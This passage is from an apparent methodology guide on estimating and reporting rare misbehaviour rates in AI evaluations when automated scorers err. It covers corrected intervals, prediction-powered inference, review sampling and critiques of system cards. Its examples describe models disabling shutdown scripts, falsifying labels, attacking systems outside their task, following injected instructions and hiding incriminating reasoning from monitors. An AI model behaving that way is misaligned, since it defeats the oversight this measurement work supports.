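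The corrected estimate is negative whenever the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. If the scorer flags 1 of 100 runs, the estimate is (0.01 − 0.02) / 0.88 = −1.1%. If the true rate were 1%, 21% of studies with 100 runs would give a negative estimate, even if the team knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly. Researchers usually report a negative estimate as 0%, but it needs an upper limit, like any other zero.

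When the scorer flags nothing, the upper bound on the true rate depends on the scorer's sensitivity. By the rule of three, 0 occurrences in 1,000 runs puts the true rate below 0.3%, but if the scorer catches only a fifth of occurrences, the bound rises to 1.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in customer-transaction agents and reported a rate of 0% for one batch. According to the paper, a reported rate of 0% puts no bound on the true rate without human labels, because the share of failures the judge misses is unknown.

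### Four false alarms in 200 clean runs

In practice, a team has to estimate both error rates. Suppose it hand-labels 200 clean runs and 50 runs with the behavior, and the scorer flags 4 of the clean runs and 45 of the others. The estimated specificity is again 98% and the estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval for the false-positive rate is 0.8% to 5.0%.

The scorer then flags 29 of 1,000 new runs. The corrected rate would be 2.4% if the false-positive rate were 0.8%, but zero if it were 2.9%, because false alarms would account for every flag. Both false-positive rates are consistent with the 200 labels.

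The standard error of the corrected rate combines three sources of uncertainty:

SE = √[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here n is the number of scored runs, m₀ the number of labeled clean runs and m₁ the number of labeled runs with the behavior. In the example, the standard error is 1.27 percentage points. The specificity estimate contributes 77% of the variance and the sensitivity estimate less than 1%. Even with unlimited scored runs, the standard error would fall only to 1.11 points, and reducing it to 0.3 points would take about 2,800 labeled clean runs.

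Many published interval methods ignore this and treat sensitivity and specificity as known, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an interval that includes all three terms, with small adjustments for low counts:

```python
from math import sqrt

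def corrected_interval(flagged, n, false_alarms, clean, caught, positive, z=1.96):
    q = (flagged + z**2 / 2) / (n + z**2)
    sp = (clean - false_alarms + 1) / (clean + 2)
    se = (caught + 1) / (positive + 2)
    j = se + sp - 1
    p = (q + sp - 1) / j
    v_sp = sp * (1 - sp) / (clean + 2)
    v_se = se * (1 - se) / (positive + 2)
    shift = 2 * z**2 * (p * v_se - (1 - p) * v_sp)
    var = q * (1 - q) / (n + z**2) + (1 - p)**2 * v_sp + p**2 * v_se
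    margin = z * sqrt(var) / j
    return max(0, p + shift - margin), min(1, p + shift + margin)

print(corrected_interval(29, 1000, 4, 200, 45, 50))   # about 0 to 0.034
```

The corrected interval is 0% to 3.4%. An ordinary Wilson interval for 29 in 1,000 is narrower, at 2.0% to 4.1%, but excludes the true rate of 1%.

Lee and colleagues tested their interval on simulated data with 1,000 scored items and 200 labels, where the scorer had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The interval's coverage stayed close to 95% at every true rate they tried, while the uncorrected interval's coverage was near zero at most of those rates. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, coverage was 95% to 99% for six models.

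They also derive a formula for dividing the labels. In the example, it recommends about 15 clean runs for every run with the behavior. Clean runs can be easy to collect. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) measured the false-positive rate of a detector of AI-written papers by testing it on papers from 2020 to 2022, assuming that people had written them. A team studying shutdown resistance could run the same tasks without a shutdown script, so that every flag is a false alarm. This works only if those runs resemble ordinary clean runs.

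Uncertain specificity can also make a safety threshold almost impossible to meet. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, which converts the limit into an observed rate and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 1%, the scorer checks 10,000 runs and the labels are the same as before. The converted limit is 2.9%, or 1.2% after subtracting the margin. But this scorer flags about 2% of clean runs, so even a model that never misbehaved would almost certainly fail. It would take about 750 labeled clean runs to give that model an even chance of passing. Feng and colleagues also warn that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures.

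### Reviewing flagged and unflagged runs

At low rates, it is usually better to have people review every flagged run and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If N runs include F confirmed occurrences among the flagged runs, and reviewers find x missed occurrences in a sample of m from the U unflagged runs, then

estimated rate = (F + U × x/m) / N

Suppose reviewers confirm 9 of the 29 flagged runs and find no occurrences in a sample of 200 of the 971 unflagged runs. The estimated rate is 9/1,000 = 0.9%. The sample rules out more than 12 missed occurrences with 95% confidence, so between 0.9% and 2.1% of these 1,000 runs show the behavior. An interval for future runs would also need to account for ordinary sampling error. This method takes 229 labels, fewer than the 250 that gave an interval of 0% to 3.4%.

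If reviewers had found one missed occurrence, it would have represented 971/200 ≈ 4.9 runs and raised the estimate to 1.4%. A team can reduce this sensitivity to a single miss by sampling more heavily from unflagged runs that look suspicious, provided it weights each group by its true size. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports that a panel of language models found major errors in 6.9% of 3,000 sampled translations, but the sample deliberately included many high-risk passages. After weighting, the estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%.

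A scorer's false-negative rate is the share of occurrences it misses, which is easy to confuse with the share of unflagged runs that contain the behavior. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) checked a classifier that looked for posts in which AI agents disclosed information about their owners. Reviewers confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts and found 6 disclosures among 361 unflagged ones. The paper reports the resulting 1.7% as a false-negative rate, but the classifier could miss far more than 1.7% of disclosures. If it flagged 500 of 10,000 posts, for example, these results would imply about 386 disclosures among the flagged posts and 158 among the rest, so it would miss 29% of them.

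Human review can also show why a scorer fails. In *SARSteer* (2025), people judged the safety of 500 answers that a language model had already labeled, without seeing its labels or which model had produced each answer. They found 43 false alarms and 3 misses. All 43 false alarms were answers that began with a clear refusal, then added harmless related content, such as why the request was dangerous. A team that finds such a pattern can rewrite the scorer's instructions, but then needs new labels to measure the revised scorer's errors.

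### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine scores with a small random sample of human labels. In its basic form, it measures how far the scorer's rate exceeds the human rate on the labeled runs and subtracts that difference from the scorer's rate on the unlabeled runs. Suppose a team has 10,000 runs and hand-labels 1,000 at random. The scorer flags 30 of the 1,000, and reviewers find 11 real occurrences, so the scorer's rate is 1.9 percentage points too high. If it flags 2.9% of the other 9,000 runs, the corrected estimate is 1.0%.

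A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

estimate = human rate on labeled runs + λ × (scorer's rate on unlabeled runs − scorer's rate on labeled runs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the scorer. PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the variance, so a poor scorer has little influence on the result.

For rare behavior, the choice of method makes a large difference. The table gives approximate standard errors for the example scorer at a true rate of 1%, with 10,000 runs and 1,000 human labels:

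| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, random labels | 0.55 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 0.49 |
| Human labels alone | 0.31 |
| PPI++ | 0.27 |
| Review of all flagged runs and 712 unflagged ones | 0.15 |

The first two methods are worse than ignoring the scorer, because its false alarms add more noise than the extra runs remove. Reviewing the flagged runs works best because those runs are the most likely to contain the behavior.

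PPI++ saves many more human labels when the scorer is more specific. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share of labels saved is roughly R², the share of the variation in human labels that the scorer explains. R² is 27% for the example scorer and would be 81% if its specificity were 99.9%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the basic method always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen when the scorer is imperfect. The paper also compares the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using human labels for 10% of the data. The 90% intervals from PPI++ had close to 90% coverage and average widths of 27 to 30 percentage points. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, and in some cases uncorrected intervals never contained the true value. The true values in the Arena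 data were all near 50%, and the simulations went no lower than 10%, so these results don't show how well the intervals work at 1%. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses machine predictions to choose what people label, reports "severe undercoverage" on a dataset of rare events.

Rogan–Gladen's one advantage, as Lee and colleagues show, is that it stays unbiased when the behavior is more common in the labeled runs than in the test runs, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference is generally biased in that case, so its labeled runs should be a random sample of the runs in the study.

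### When the scorer's errors differ between models

If a scorer has the same error rates for two models, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, so it is smaller but has the right sign. If the error rates differ, the observed rates can differ even when the true rates are equal.

Suppose two models both have a true rate of 1%, and the scorer's sensitivity is 90% for both. Its specificity is 98% for the first model and 99.5% for the second, perhaps because the first model discusses shutdown more often in its reasoning. The observed rates are then 2.9% and 1.4%. With 2,000 runs per model, the expected counts are 58 and 28, and a pooled z-test gives p = 0.001. More runs would strengthen the apparent evidence that the models differ, even though their true rates are equal.

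A scorer that is equally accurate on two systems can still produce different observed rates when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the scorer is 80% accurate on each. The observed rates are 46% and 60% because the scorer's errors are mostly misses for the first system and mostly false alarms for the second. The paper recommends publishing the scorer's performance separately for each system.

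Safety scorers do vary in this way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels of answers to harmful requests. On direct requests, one judge was 45% accurate on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate on answers from a larger Gemma model. The comparison included only answers that another judge had already flagged, of which people considered just 22% harmful. This excluded obvious refusals, so accuracy is probably higher on ordinary runs. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes wrong even when almost unanimous.

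The audit also found that scoring errors could reverse a ranking of attacks. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which creates many chances for false positives from the judge. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterward.

A correction based on the wrong error rates can make matters worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Youden's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in accuracy:

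| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 4.8 | |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models turned a small lead into a large deficit. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval did not contain the true value. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and computing an interval for the difference before using one set of error rates for both.

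For rare behavior, it is safer to review all flagged runs and a random sample of unflagged runs from each model, using reviewers who don't know which model produced each run. The estimates then don't depend on the scorer making the same errors for both models.

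## Writing the report and checking a published one

Readers need the counts and choices behind a published rate to judge it. The invented study below brings together the items from earlier sections. In it, a team tests whether adding a sentence that tells a model to allow shutdown makes the model disable the shutdown script less often.

### A model results table

| Item | Original prompt | With added sentence | Why readers need it |
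|---|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 1,012 | 1,009 | Shows how many runs are missing from the rate |
| Excluded: crashed before any output | 12 | 9 | Exclusions can raise or lower a rate |
| Runs counted | 1,000 | 1,000 | No interval is possible without the denominator |
| Runs that reached the shutdown warning | 870 | 884 | Gives the rate at the decision point |
| Runs with the behavior | 40 | 10 | Relative precision depends mostly on this count |
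| Rate | 4.0% | 1.0% | |
| Scenarios × wordings × runs | 25 × 4 × 10 | 25 × 4 × 10 | Runs that share a scenario tend to turn out alike |
| Trained models | 1 | 1 | Other training seeds could give other rates |
| Scenarios with any occurrence | 13 of 25 | 7 of 25 | Shows whether one scenario produced the whole rate |
| 95% interval (Wilson, effective sample size from 25 scenarios) | 2.2% to 7.3% | 0.5% to 2.1% | Methods disagree when counts are low |
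| Scorer's flags that reviewers confirmed | 40 of 52 | 10 of 17 | False alarms can outnumber real cases |
| Occurrences in 500 unflagged runs | 0 | 0 | Limits how many cases the scorer missed |

The report also needs three items that apply to the whole study:

- **All conditions tried.** The team compared four candidate sentences in a pilot and took the best one into the main study. The best of several candidates usually looks better than it is, so the table contains only fresh runs.
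- **The stopping rule.** The plan fixed 1,000 runs per condition, with no test before the end. Stopping at the first significant result would have made a false positive more likely.
- **Run-level data.** A public file has one row per run, with the scenario, wording, sampling seed, scorer's mark and reviewer's mark.

The file lets readers redo the analysis. With the original prompt, the counts by scenario were 9, 7, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and twelve zeros. With the added sentence, the counts in the same order were 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and twelve zeros. A reader who had only the total of 40 in 1,000 would have to assume the runs were independent and would get an interval of 3.0% to 5.4%, about half as wide as the correct one.

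Two sentences are enough to state the result: "The model disabled the shutdown script in 40 of 1,000 runs with the original prompt (4.0%, 95% interval 2.2% to 7.3%) and in 10 of 1,000 with the added sentence (1.0%, 95% interval 0.5% to 2.1%). In scenarios like the 25 tested, the added sentence lowered this model's rate by an estimated 3.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8, paired by scenario)."

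### What the 16% figure measures

Few benchmark papers report this much. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 71 of these articles (16.0%) "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results."

That definition is broader than most retellings suggest. The reviewers answered a question about which statistical methods an article used to aggregate and compare results, and the examples included a mean with a variance. An article that reported standard deviations with its scores could therefore count without running a statistical test. Bean and colleagues later shorten the finding to "any statistical testing," but the share of articles with a formal test may be well below 16%.

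The figure is also limited evidence about safety work. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks measured alignment, and the sample leaves out reports that companies publish themselves. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed moderately across all categorical questions (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, adds that a difference reported without statistics is not necessarily noise.

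Claims about "similar scenarios" assume a random sample, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review drew any of their items at random from a defined set of tasks.

### Two system cards from September 2026

A system card describes a company's tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives full counts for several low rates, especially those from outside testers. In a simulated cybersecurity challenge by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra showed unwanted behavior, including attacks on outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

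If the runs are independent, a reader can use these counts to calculate intervals of 0.1% to 1.4% for 2 in 500 and 0.11% to 0.27% for 17 in 10,000. But Apollo warned that its low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often mentioned being tested and the testing period was short.

Other results in the card are harder to use. A table of misbehavior in simulated workplaces lists rates as low as 0.0% without the number of runs. In a test that tempted models to attack a system outside their assigned task, OpenAI reports that Sol did so 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI rightly cautions that this result "does not establish" that Astra would respect every boundary, but the text gives no run count, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on Astra's rate.

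A reader can sometimes work out the minimum number of runs from another reported percentage. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of the same runs. If that figure is a simple share of runs, there were at least 75, because no whole number of successes in fewer runs gives a percentage that rounds to 1.3%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of the behavior that was never observed is then at most 3.9%.

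Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 handles one very low rate well. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios to plant malicious instructions that the model would follow. It succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, and in 5 of 2,800 against Claude Opus 5, all in one scenario. Anthropic calls the difference indistinguishable from noise. An exact test supports this, because if each of the seven successes were equally likely to occur against either model, a split at least as uneven as 2 and 5 would happen 45% of the time.

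The results table, however, has no intervals and bolds the best score in each column. A note explains that the bolding ignores the margin of error, but someone who skims the table will assume the bolded score is truly the best.

Anthropic also concludes too much from a similar count in a separate passage on prompt injection. Some requests to Fable 5.1 go to an older fallback model. Attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs with the fallback and 4 of 5,471 without it, and Anthropic concludes from this that the fallback does not degrade robustness. But the rate with the fallback has a Wilson interval of 0.01% to 0.34%, so the data are also compatible with a fallback model several times as vulnerable. A claim of no degradation would need a non-inferiority test with a stated margin.

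### Why error bars need labels

An error bar may show one standard error, a 95% interval or something else, and all of these look the same on a chart. For 15 occurrences in 100 runs, an error bar of one standard error on each side runs from 11.4% to 18.6%, while the 95% Wilson interval runs from 9.3% to 23.3%.

A one-standard-error bar contains the true value in about 68% of studies when the normal approximation holds. The percentage can be lower for rare behavior, and is 55% with 100 runs and a true rate of 1%.

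Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, warns that readers treat standard-error bars as nearly certain to contain the true value. The mistake matters most in comparisons. If two bars of equal length just touch, the evidence of a difference is weak when they show one standard error (p is about 0.16) but strong when they show 95% intervals (p is about 0.006).

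Arawjo found that AI companies mostly plot standard errors and often leave them unlabeled. He praises the evaluator METR for labeling its 95% intervals. Anthropic described some of its error bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems," which doesn't specify whether they show a standard error or an interval. The phrase suggests that Anthropic held the set of problems fixed when computing the bars, so they would not include the variation from using different problems.

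A good label, such as "Bars show 95% Wilson intervals that allow for variation between scenarios," covers both points. Arawjo also suggests bars that fade gradually toward the 99% and 99.9% limits, so readers do not treat the end of the 95% interval as a sharp boundary.

### Official guidance

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary practices, including some for analysis and reporting. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends publishing confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalizing a result beyond the benchmark's scope. Because the draft accepts either measure, a report must still label which one it gives.

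A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), covers the statistics in more detail. It separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to paraphrases. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population, according to NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues ask evaluators to state which quantity they are estimating and to disclose the statistical model and its assumptions.

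The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments that includes the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, published advice for outside evaluators in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends using power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough items, and checking automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. It also recommends that evaluators who adjust a test as they go record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

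That document explicitly excludes propensity evaluations (tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), tests of agents, and the interpretation of results. A shutdown study falls under all three exclusions. The NIST publications also focus on benchmarks, most of which measure skill, so a team that measures rare misbehavior has to adapt the advice, for example by giving an upper bound instead of a standard error when the count is zero.

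### Checking a headline claim

OpenAI's system card opens with the claim that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. A later section gives the difference as "53% fewer severity level 3 actions." The claim is a good one to check because OpenAI published the counts.

The tasks came from OpenAI employees' past use of Codex, the company's coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had each model produce a new final turn, while another language model simulated tool responses. An automated monitor then rated misbehavior from 0 to 4, based on the model's written reasoning. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

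Readers can check the claimed 53% reduction by recovering the counts. The monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 tasks at level 3 or above for Astra (0.063%) and 73 of 54,218 for Sol (0.135%). Since 34 is 53% less than 73, the arithmetic is right. But these flags are not confirmed actions, and the claim depends on only 107 of them, even though the monitor covered 54,218 tasks for each model.

**Recomputing the interval.** The Katz log interval (see "Testing whether two models or conditions differ") puts Astra's rate at 31% to 70% of Sol's, a reduction of 30% to 69%. In absolute terms, Astra had 7.2 fewer flags per 10,000 tasks, with a Newcombe interval of 3.5 to 11.1. The pooled z-test gives p = 0.0002. Both models ran the same tasks, so a McNemar test would be more suitable, but it requires the number of tasks flagged for both models. Any overlap would strengthen the evidence for a difference.

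Tasks from one employee or project may produce similar behavior, so a reader needs to know how many employees or projects the flags came from. The published totals don't include this, but a reader can still calculate how much clustering would make the result nonsignificant. The z-score is 3.77, so the difference stays significant unless the design effect exceeds (3.77/1.96)² = 3.7. If the flags came in groups of four, each from a single project, p would rise to 0.06. Such strong clustering seems unlikely across so many tasks, but a table of flags by project would show whether it occurred.

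**Number of comparisons.** The card contains dozens of comparisons, and the monitor tracks 11 categories of misbehavior. If OpenAI could have chosen any of 100 results for its overview, a Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value only to 0.016. Milder flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although flags for searching for credentials increased. Selection therefore doesn't plausibly explain the overall drop.

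The scorer is the weakest part of the claim. The monitor reads the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious actions but only 37% of Astra's, equal true rates would produce the observed counts. False alarms could instead make the reduction look smaller than it is. If 20 flags for each model were false, the real counts would be 14 for Astra and 53 for Sol, a reduction of 74%.

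A related concern is that the models may have recognized the test. Signs of this appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model showed such signs and found a similar reduction, about 57%. This check would miss any awareness that the models did not put into words.

The data support this rewritten claim: "In simulated continuations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, an automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53% (95% interval 30% to 69%, assuming independent tasks). The reduction in actual serious misbehavior could be larger or smaller, because the monitor may not be equally accurate for both models."
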